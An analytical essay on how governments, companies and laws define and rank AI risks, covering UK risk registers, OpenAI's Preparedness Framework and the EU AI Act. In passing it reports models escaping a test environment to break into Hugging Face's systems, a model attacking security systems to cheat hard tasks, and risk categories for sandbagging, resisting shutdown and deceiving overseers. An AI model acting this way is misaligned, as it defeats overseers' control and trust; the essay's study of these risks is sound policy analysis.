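Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue more broadly that people who present risks as objective have already chosen what to name, measure and address. Institutions build taxonomies for their own purposes, and companies prefer words such as "mitigations" and "safeguards", which direct attention to technical fixes and away from people's rights. Their example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. News reports described a "rogue" agent, but an independent investigation found that several human decisions had contributed.

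The Delphi study provides some evidence for this view. Its designers chose to count $100 billion as catastrophic and not to include a column for loneliness. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the team says the bank didn't influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Of the 211 experts whose region is known, 79 percent were from Europe or North America and only two were from Africa. The panel considered users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but the survey included them only if they were also experts on AI risk.

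Everyone who ranks risks has to make such choices, so making them doesn't by itself discredit a list. A list that put human rights first would also reflect the values of the people who made it. Whether others can see the choices and challenge them matters more. Saeri and colleagues published their thresholds, their data and a selection of the experts' comments, including the one that called a question severely flawed. Anyone who thinks $100 billion is too low a threshold can explain which results a higher one might change.

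The panel ranked the risk from concentration of power close to the risk from weapons. Saeri and colleagues conclude that developers' safety teams can't solve problems that come from market structure.

Openness is less useful for questions the survey never asked. Reweighting the answers cannot show how serious loneliness is, or what call-centre workers would have ranked first. Saeri and colleagues suggest that later surveys weight their samples to better represent different stakeholder groups. Asking some of the people the panel considered most vulnerable would be a good start. They would probably need a different questionnaire, with questions such as what has happened to their jobs, because few people can estimate the probability of a $100 billion loss.

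## Separating chronic from acute risks: the UK government's two registers

The experts in the MIT survey rated sudden and slow risks on one scale, but the UK government assesses them in separate documents. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines as discrete, time-limited events that need a sudden emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The Chronic Risks Analysis covers long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or people's way of life, such as climate change and the growing use of AI.

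Chronic risks used to get much less attention. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) has three pages on them, according to its contents page. In a House of Lords debate in January 2023, a member of a committee on risk planning called the system "completely deficient" at assessing and planning for chronic risks (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). The government published its first full assessment of them, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025.

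### How the National Risk Register scores an emergency

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. The July 2026 edition has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. A government department is responsible for each risk and describes its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under older official guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, departments were to base the scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, data and past events. Using a reasonable worst case for every risk prevents officials from comparing the best case for one with the worst case for another.

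The department then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and panels of experts review the result.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

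Likelihood is the chance of a risk occurring within five years for accidents and natural hazards, but within two years for deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster. This makes the scores harder to compare. For example, a cyberattack with a 4 percent chance of happening within two years scores 3. A flood with the same constant yearly chance has a 9.7 percent chance of happening within five years, so it scores 4.

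Planning for a single scenario can also prepare a country for the wrong emergency. Before Covid-19, the government based its pandemic scenario on influenza. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials are now reviewing the method, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and will make changes from 2027.

Slow harms fit this method badly. In the earlier example, trust in the news falls by one point a year for ten years. A scenario in which trust falls five points within five years is very likely, but it leaves out half of the decline and would probably score low for impact because nothing happens that needs an emergency response. A scenario in which trust suddenly collapses has a greater impact but is extremely unlikely.

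Floods also vary in size, but officials can still choose one scenario to plan for. They can use it to estimate how many boats and shelters they may need, and preparations for a large flood also help in a small one. They have no equivalent supplies to stockpile for a decline in trust.

### Foresight instead of probabilities

The government's own reason for using a different method is that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes traditional assessments of probability and impact "less effective". The UK Government used three steps instead:

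1. **Evidence review.** Officials gathered research on each risk and asked academics and other departments to challenge it.
2. **Futures work.** They used existing government scenarios and, where there were none, held workshops to work out how the risk might develop.
3. **Impact mapping.** They identified which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

This is a form of foresight, which explores several possible futures without predicting which one will happen. The government's reason for choosing it is only partly convincing. The MIT survey's experts gave probabilities for slow harms, and a forecaster could estimate the chance that trust in the news will fall below 40 percent by 2031. Slow harms are hard to describe as a single emergency, but the government could have dropped the emergency scenario and kept the probabilities.

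Officials chose the 26 chronic risks by consulting experts inside and outside government. The account of the method gives no rule for including or excluding a risk. The list has seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitical, environmental, societal, biosecurity, and economic. The risks vary widely in breadth. Climate change is listed as one risk, while animal diseases, plant pests and foodborne diseases are listed separately.

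All but one of the 26 listed risks have an entry. The exception is end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. A note says the analysis of its effects is "under review". A missing assessment would leave an obvious gap on a scored matrix, but here the only sign is an asterisk in the list, and the description of the method still includes an assessment of all 26.

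The government also suggests an exercise for organisations using the analysis. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random to help it notice unexpected connections, and writes short scenarios in which the risks combine. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, and firms can't hire more security staff because of a skills shortage. The group then works out the consequences over periods of up to 20 years and chooses its three most important responses.

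This could help a company find a weakness it had missed. But two groups could pick different risks and end up with different priorities, and nobody could add up their answers to get a national picture.

### The entry on AI

The entry on the use and capability of AI defines AI as machines that perform cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning and solving problems. It focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, although many of the risks also apply to simpler systems.

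The section on current evidence covers biased decisions, privacy, copyright, fraud, child sexual abuse material, disinformation, energy use and work. On work, the UK Government expects that frontier AI could lead businesses to combine people with AI more than to fully automate jobs, but warns that automation could still disrupt industries and reduce income tax revenue.

The one statistic the entry highlights is that the computing power developers use to train AI models doubles every three to four months, an 8- to 16-fold increase each year. This measures an input to AI, and the entry has no figure for lost jobs, falling trust or any other harm to people. A reader who returned to it in five years would therefore have no baseline for measuring how those harms had changed.

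The possible futures are in two groups:

- **Short term:** AI-generated disinformation could increase mistrust of government, the media and technology companies, especially among people who have lost jobs. Easier access to AI could also help less skilled criminals.
- **Longer term:** AI could cause unemployment and a lack of training opportunities, although it might also open some jobs to people with fewer skills. Countries might enter an AI arms race.

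Most lists treat job loss from AI and mistrust of institutions as separate diffuse harms. If people who lose work to AI are also more likely to stop trusting institutions, the first harm makes the second worse.

The measures listed against these risks are much narrower. They are a laboratory for AI security research, a health service AI lab, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. None deals directly with jobs, even though the entry calls monitoring AI's effect on employment "crucial".

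A diagram at the end connects AI to seven other risks. The five chronic risks are organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the power of technology companies, and harm to vulnerable people. The two acute risks are cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Who owns a risk that appears in five entries

AI is also connected to chronic risks that have entries of their own.

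| Chronic risk | Connection with AI |
|---|---|
| Reliance on digital platforms | Platforms collect data that developers use to train AI, and companies build AI into the platforms |
| Dominance of technology companies | The largest companies can afford to develop AI, which makes them more powerful |
| Disinformation and misinformation | AI makes false material more convincing, and people also spread false claims about AI |
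| Skills shortages | Firms need more security staff to resist AI-designed attacks |

The mapping can reveal feedback loops that a plain list would not show. For example, the entry on technology companies describes how their dominance gives them more money to develop AI, and the entry on AI describes how owning the best tools concentrates their power further. This loop could matter a good deal in the UK, where two companies held 70 to 90 percent of the cloud computing market in 2023.

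However, the diagrams don't show how strong each link is. The link between AI and biological weapons looks much like the one between AI and biased decisions, so a reader can't tell which deserves more attention. The diagrams also show only examples of links, and the one for AI leaves out skills shortages, although the text beside it warns about a lack of training opportunities.

Spreading AI across five entries makes it harder to decide who should act. Each acute risk has a lead department, but the entries on AI, platforms and technology companies don't name one. Different bodies are also responsible for the measures they list. The AI Security Institute tests models, the Competition and Markets Authority regulates powerful digital firms, and online safety law covers harmful content. If trust in the news fell because of fakes, chatbots' mistakes and the way platforms promote content, each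 body could reasonably think most of the problem was another's responsibility.

The government already has a way to divide responsibility for acute risks that affect everyone. According to its update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry (UK Government, 2025), the energy department would lead on restoring electricity in a national power cut. Other departments would deal with the effects on their own sectors, such as hospitals and schools, while the Cabinet Office coordinated them. The government could treat a decline in trust similarly, with one department responsible for measuring the whole decline and others for particular causes.

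### How AI enters the acute register

In the acute register, AI mainly makes other risks worse. The UK Government notes that AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. The 2026 edition also adds risks that reflect a growing dependence on technology, including a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the global IT outage of July 2024.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced another addition, interference in democratic processes. The guide to the register also mentions hostile states that use disinformation to erode public trust. A loss of trust can therefore count towards an acute risk if a foreign government is behind it, but would be only a chronic risk if it came from chatbots' mistakes and local pranksters.

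An MP asked whether the government's next risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department had a separate AI risk register that included loss of control.

This was a weak answer, because an AI system could escape human control within hours and need an immediate response. The government has since begun to prepare for such emergencies. In October 2026 the minister for AI announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, systems that act on their own. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said such systems might "act beyond their instructions".

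### What slow harms gain and lose without a score

The best argument for separate documents is that slow harms would probably rank low on the matrix. A gradual fall in trust might score 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, while a pandemic scores 4 and 5. If ministers concentrated on risks that scored high on both, they would never get to the fall in trust, but a separate document guarantees that somebody will at least describe it.

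But the government still funds its work on both kinds of risk from one budget. When ministers decide how to spend it, they have a score, a scenario and a responsible department for a pandemic, but only a few pages of possibilities for a chronic risk. Separate documents keep slow harms from being ranked below acute risks, but slow harms can still lose funding to them.

Scores can also prompt action. For example, the UK government said that an acute risk will become a priority for a national exercise if its impact rises substantially. Chronic risks are not scored, so they have no such trigger. The government also updates the acute assessment on a rolling basis, and plans to publish the next Chronic Risks Analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

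Giving all 26 chronic risks a score from 1 to 5 would bring back the problem of comparing deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. It would be better to avoid that comparison by tracking one or two indicators for each risk and setting a level at which a named minister must respond. For example, the government could survey trust in the news every year and require a report to Parliament if trust fell five points below its 2026 level.

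The government is already doing something like this for biodiversity loss, another of the 26 chronic risks. The Cabinet Office reports that, after a separate assessment of the danger to national security, the government commissioned a three-year research programme on indicators and early warning systems.

There is some evidence that officials use the Chronic Risks Analysis. Whenever departments update the acute register, they must now show how chronic risks contribute to the acute risks they own, which could improve the acute scores. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), a similar exercise, scores emergencies from 1 to 5 and treats antimicrobial resistance as affecting how bad several of them will be.

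But this duty covers a chronic risk only where it contributes to an emergency. AI-designed ransomware qualifies because it makes a cyberattack more likely. If young workers slowly lose chances to train, this may never lead to an emergency, in which case no department would have to report it.

There is little other evidence that the Chronic Risks Analysis has been used. The Cabinet Office's review of the first year includes one paragraph on it, which describes its purpose but does not mention any decision that it changed. A speaker in the House of Lords argued that a planned defence bill should cover the analysis's "slow-burn threats" as well as acute ones, according to Westminster Brief's *Defence Readiness Bill*.

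Some MPs seem to think the acute register matters more. *Calling for changes to the national risk register* (Berry, 2026) describes a letter in which Berry and three other MPs asked the government to add risks from the country's lack of "digital sovereignty", or control over the technology it depends on. The Chronic Risks Analysis already covered dependence on a few global technology companies. The MPs may have been thinking of sudden events, such as a foreign supplier cutting off a service, but they may also have expected the acute register to get more attention.

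Parliament's most recent criticism is that planning is fragmented. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published in November, found that most plans address one emergency at a time and that dozens of strategies and committees don't link up. This applies more to emergency plans than to the Chronic Risks Analysis, which maps connections. But the committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) also calls for a single national strategy with measurable objectives. Most of the possible futures in the analysis's AI entry would need much more precise wording before anyone could measure progress against them.

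### Five futures for AI in 2030

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible futures for policymakers to test their plans against. It updates a set from 2023 because AI had changed so much. In March 2024, the best models could complete software tasks of about four minutes with a 50 percent success rate. By February 2026, they could complete 12-hour tasks at the same rate.

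For the original set, officials and more than 70 experts identified five uncertainties about AI that were important and hard to predict. They described two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the combinations that didn't make sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

The new set has six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. The Government Office for Science separated job displacement from adoption because widespread use of AI doesn't always mean widespread job losses.

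| Scenario | AI's abilities in 2030 | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses in certain sectors and roles |
| Open Frontier | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most humans at most cognitive tasks | Workers adapt and many new roles appear |
| Transformation Economy | As good as most humans at most cognitive tasks | Widespread losses |
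| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses |

The AI entry lists possible developments one by one, while these scenarios show how they might combine. The first two scenarios have the same level of AI ability but different job losses, and so do the next two. In Open Frontier, progress slows but many people still lose work. A government that watched only the abilities of the newest models could therefore miss a large part of the harm. The scenarios also assume no new action by the UK government, so officials can see what a policy would change.

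They end in 2030, though, which is early for a chronic risk. The exercise in the Chronic Risks Analysis extends up to 20 years ahead.

The Government Office for Science deliberately gives no likelihood for any scenario. It argues that when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, more data or probability calculations can't remove the uncertainty. But it does judge likelihood elsewhere in the same document. For example, it expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI and says AI systems will "likely" become more autonomous.

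Readers can still supply their own probabilities when none are given, and partition dependence could lead them to split these equally among the scenarios. With five scenarios, Take-Off would get 20 percent and slow progress 40 percent, simply because two scenarios describe slow progress and only one describes Take-Off.

A minister doesn't need probabilities to approve a retraining scheme that is worth its cost in all five scenarios. But suppose a safety programme costs £1 billion and would prevent £10 billion of damage in Take-Off and none in the other four. On expected cost alone, it is worth funding only if the chance of Take-Off is above 10 percent. A minister who thought all five scenarios equally likely would approve it, and one who thought the chance of Take-Off was 5 percent would not.

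## Criteria that decide what a company tracks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The UK government can list a risk in its Chronic Risks Analysis without committing anyone to act on it. Some AI companies publish frameworks that cover far fewer risks but attach specific duties to each one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it must do when a model has them.

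The latest published version appears to be from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), this was because models were approaching or reaching the most dangerous levels the framework describes. But OpenAI still used the three categories of the 2025 version to assess its newest models in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November.

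### Five tests for a risk

In the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: there is a plausible threat model (a step-by-step account of how the ability could lead to harm) that ends in severe harm.
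4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome as described, at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of actor, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

OpenAI took its criteria partly from a framework published by Meta. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

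This definition doesn't require a single event and has no time limit, so losses that build up slowly can qualify. One expert in the MIT survey imagined a million unemployed software engineers, which would meet the economic threshold in about two years. But that threshold is high compared with the one for deaths. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 deaths and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the definition equates one death with $100 million, compared with $100,000 on the MIT survey's scale and the roughly $10 million that US regulators use. OpenAI's definition also doesn't include harm to rights, trust or democracy, so a stolen election is severe only if it leads to deaths, injuries or economic damage.

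### Tracked and Research Categories

OpenAI calls the abilities that meet all five criteria Tracked Categories. Research Categories are abilities that don't meet all five but could still cause or contribute to severe harm.

| Category | Type | The ability |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Helping people to make biological or chemical weapons |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Finding software flaws and carrying out attacks |
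| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Speeding up AI research, including research on the system itself |
| Long-range autonomy | Research | Carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction |
| Sandbagging | Research | Performing differently in safety tests than in real use |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research | Surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown |
| Undermining safeguards | Research | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging controls |
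| Nuclear and radiological | Research | Helping people to make nuclear or radiological weapons |

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it would open a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

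Research Categories have no such thresholds. For these, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop ways to measure the ability and publish summaries where it can. Some abilities are in this group because nobody can measure them rigorously yet. Others aren't direct dangers but could weaken the safeguards against other risks.

### A weapon, a campaign and a slow loss of influence

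All eight categories describe something a model can do rather than a change in society. The criteria responsible for this are easier to identify when applied to three risks: a biological weapon, mass persuasion, and a slow loss of human influence over institutions. OpenAI has not published answers in this form, so the answers for the last two risks are debatable.

| Criterion | Biological weapon | Mass persuasion | Slow loss of influence |
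|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Measurable | Yes, by testing laboratory knowledge | Partly | Hardly at all |
| Severe | Yes | Only if deaths or large losses follow | Probably, in its late stages |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Depends on the description | The end state is, but most steps aren't |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Only if nobody can undo the result | Yes, if it becomes irreversible |

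Biological and chemical weapons easily meet the framework's criteria for tracking. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives a person with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from forming the idea to releasing the agent, and include questions on how to fix failed laboratory procedures. An epidemic takes weeks to spread, but the harm counts as irremediable because nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

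The fifth criterion requires a harm to be instantaneous *or* irremediable, so a slow harm can meet it if it cannot be remedied. For example, if benefits offices stopped checking software's decisions until no official knew how to, and nobody was left to teach them, that outcome could meet the criterion even if it took thirty years. The criterion excludes slow harms that can be remedied, which makes some sense because people can deal with them after they appear.

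OpenAI doesn't say, though, whether a remedy is "feasible" whenever it is technically possible or only when somebody is reasonably likely to carry it out. In any given year, a government could pay officials to start checking decisions again, but it might never have a good enough reason to. If technical possibility is enough, the slow loss fails the criterion until it is too late to do anything, but under the second reading it might meet the criterion much earlier.

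The measurability criterion excludes far more. Two countries could use the same model to decide benefit claims, with officials checking every decision in one and none in the other. Any test of the model would give the same score for both countries, but only the second would be losing control of its benefits system. The score can't closely track the harm because the harm depends mainly on how institutions use the model. A biological attack also depends on someone wanting to carry it out, but lack of expertise is a real obstacle, and a test can show whether the model removes it.

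Whether an outcome is "net new" depends heavily on how someone describes it. "AI changes public opinion" would fail, because people were swaying voters long before 2021. A campaign that has a separate half-hour conversation with each of four million voters could qualify, because the criterion explicitly allows for differences in cost, scale and actor. Those conversations would take two million hours and cost $30 million if people did the work for $15 an hour. If a chatbot could do it for a small fraction of that, a small group could afford what had once required a rich campaign.

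This problem is worse for the slow loss of influence. Most of the steps towards a world whose institutions no longer need people would not be new, although that world certainly would be. For example, a benefits office could have stopped checking its software's decisions in 2021. A company that assesses each step separately will find nothing new in any of them, and the change as a whole will become obviously new only after most of it has happened.

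The fixed baseline does help detect slow harms. A company that compared each model only with the previous one could miss a large change made up of small ones, like the inspector who compared each year's manual checks with the previous year's. Comparing every model with the tools of 2021 avoids this. But OpenAI doesn't use that baseline everywhere. For the High threshold in AI self-improvement, it compares researchers' output with their output in 2024. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the framework, Mowshowitz (2025) points out that with a 2021 baseline, the models of 2025 would already have been very close to the threshold.

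### What happened to persuasion

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) published in December 2023, covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each of these four categories had four risk levels. OpenAI could release only models that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing only models that scored High or lower.

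| Level | The model is as persuasive as | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | Release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | Neither |

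In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria, which concern severe harm. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would instead handle these risks through measures including the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into influence operations. OpenAI also helps run C2PA, a group that develops ways to show where images and videos came from, and has supported state laws on the subject in Florida and California.

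Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but denies that this excuses OpenAI, because no public campaign could protect people from a model that can talk almost anyone into anything. OpenAI never stated which criterion persuasion fails. The only technical explanation Mowshowitz could find was that it fails the fifth criterion. But Mowshowitz argues that persuasion could be irremediable, because the people who would have to reverse the damage would have been persuaded not to.

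This argument is good for the Critical level but weaker for a model that writes about as well as a newspaper columnist, because rivals can use the same model to argue back. The third criterion may be a bigger obstacle than the fifth. The definition of severe harm doesn't cover harm to democracy, so persuasion could fail the third criterion even if its effects were permanent.

OpenAI's reasons also don't explain why it left persuasion out of the Research Categories. These categories are by definition for abilities that don't meet the tracking criteria, so persuasion's failure to meet them can't be the explanation. The need for solutions outside the company doesn't explain the omission either. OpenAI kept nuclear weapons as a Research Category even though it can't study them fully without classified information, and it plans to work with the US government on them. It could have treated persuasion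 the same way, with lawmakers and election officials as partners.

However, the old High threshold would have been very hard to apply. Researchers can randomly assign people to read an article by a model or by a human and compare how many change their minds. They can't do the same with a "country-wide change agent", because there is no standard change agent to compare a model with and no country available for the test.

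The old levels were also a poor guide to small effects on many people. Suppose candidate A leads candidate B by 60,000 votes in an election with ten million voters. Four million of the voters then discuss the election with a chatbot, and 1 percent of those switch from A to B. Those 40,000 switched votes change the margin by 80,000, so B wins by 20,000. In a trial with 1,000 volunteers, the same chatbot would change about ten votes, which researchers could easily attribute to chance.

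OpenAI knew about this kind of risk in 2023, when it wrote that a Medium model could affect politics much as "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" would. But the old framework allowed OpenAI to release Medium models, so it would not have stopped the chatbot in the example either. The change in 2025 therefore made less difference to diffuse persuasion than the critics suggest, though it did remove a limit on extremely persuasive models.

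### What a clear threshold makes possible

Narrow criteria have worked best in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for dangerous actions wherever it worked as an agent.

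By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In test results OpenAI published, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Another test gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

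Outsiders can test these numbers in a way they can't test a promise to take persuasion seriously. With a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, such as software that looks for abuse, but the calculation shows which questions to ask about those defences.

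A similar safeguard would also be hard to design for most diffuse harms. A model can refuse a request to break into a power company because the request is usually wrong in itself. But requests for help with a campaign speech, a school essay or a junior employee's report are normally harmless. Any damage comes from millions of them together, and a model that refused 91.5 percent of them would be useless.

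A short list also lets a company concentrate its effort. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. The company would find that expense hard to justify for dozens of risks with no agreed measure. The thresholds can also distinguish between models released on the same day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two versions of GPT-6.2 as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, but only the Astra version as High for self-improvement.

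Astra's case is mixed evidence for the framework, though, because OpenAI had other reasons to slow down, including a recent break-in to Hugging Face's systems by another of its models. The 2025 document was also incomplete. It called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before there was an update, so OpenAI wrote new requirements over several weeks, pausing some of the work and continuing smaller-scale work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critique, points out that the document also has very little on the tests themselves, so a reader has to look for them in the report on each model.

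### What goes unwatched

Mowshowitz objects more broadly to the assumption that a company can list in advance the ways its models might cause harm. An approach that defends only against dangers someone can describe in detail will miss the others. The 2023 version partly addressed this with a continual search for "unknown unknowns", or kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had identified yet. The 2025 version has no such programme. OpenAI reviews the Tracked Categories periodically and when it learns something significant, but this works only if somebody is already looking for new risks.

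Mowshowitz would have OpenAI keep tracking risks that it can name but not measure, relying on judgement until better tests exist. If the company suspected that a model was at the High level, it would have to treat it as High. This would be reasonable for autonomous replication, where experts can examine a particular model and disagree about what it can do. It would be less useful for a slow loss of human influence, because experts might agree completely about the model and still disagree about what thousands of institutions will do with it over twenty years.

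Outside the framework, OpenAI studies how its products affect users' emotional well-being, tests them for bias and investigates people who use them for propaganda. The June 2026 policy agenda from OpenAI (2026) has headings for workforce changes, deepfakes and young people's safety. The framework requires the company to add safeguards or delay a release if a cybersecurity test goes badly, but it would not require any response if a study found that heavy users were becoming lonelier.

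Besides tests before release, OpenAI already uses another kind of trigger. A model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second condition a lagging indicator, because it shows a change only after the change has begun. Mowshowitz objects that several generations of models might appear before anyone noticed, and by then it could be too late.

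That objection is serious where change is very fast, but much weaker for harms that build up over decades. A company could use lagging indicators for some of those. For example, it could measure each year how often users accept a model's advice on an important decision without asking a question, and commit to an outside review if the share rose by ten percentage points. It couldn't measure a whole society this way, since it sees only its own users, and a rise might mean that the advice had improved. But the review could examine why the share rose, and the company would no longer need to predict the harm from a test of the model.

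### Manipulation at other companies

Other developers use different criteria. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. Google DeepMind (2025) updated the framework in September, narrowing the definitions of these levels to the threats that need the strictest treatment, but also adding a level for harmful manipulation. This level covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. In April 2026, the company added a further set of "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

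A company can therefore focus on severe harm and still include manipulation. But Google DeepMind's definition concerns misuse, so a gradual change in what people believe would fit it poorly if no one were manipulating them. OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with EU and Californian law, but it sets no levels for this risk and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

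In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic also publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses records of conversations with its model, Claude, to estimate what kinds of work people use the model for. Repeated over several years, these estimates could show people handing over more of the tasks that beginners used to do. They can't show whether employers hired fewer beginners as a result, because that would take employment records that no AI company holds.

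## Systemic risk in law: the EU and California

OpenAI chose the criteria in its Preparedness Framework and can change them. It has less freedom under two laws that also cover the most advanced models, the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The EU defines systemic risk broadly enough to include many diffuse harms, but the code of practice that turns this definition into duties makes only four risks compulsory to assess. California's law is narrower still, because its main test covers only harm from a single incident.

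### The AI Act's definition

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. The risk must also have a significant impact on "the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which includes the businesses that build products on a model.

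This definition does not require an event, a date or an identifiable victim. Damage to rights or society can build up slowly, and the word "reach" suits harms that are tiny for each person but affect millions. The requirement hardest for diffuse harms to meet is that the risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

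*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes three ways to read "specific". The table applies each reading to a sudden risk and a diffuse one.

| To be "specific", a risk must | Help with cyberattacks | False answers from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Be of a kind that only the most advanced models pose | Excluded, because older models can help too | Excluded |
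| Be significantly greater in the most advanced models | Included if they help attackers much more | Doubtful |
| Come from an ability that the most advanced models have, even if older ones share it | Included | Included |

Hacker and colleagues prefer the loosest reading but conclude that current law supports the one that requires a significantly greater risk. False answers are hard to classify under that reading because the definition doesn't specify whether to compare the risk per answer or the total risk. One study they cite found that GPT-3.5 invented information 40 percent of the time and GPT-4 29 percent. At those rates, if people asked the older model 100 million questions and the newer one 200 million, the older model would give 40 million false answers and the newer one 58 million. The total would be higher for the newer model even though its risk per answer is lower.

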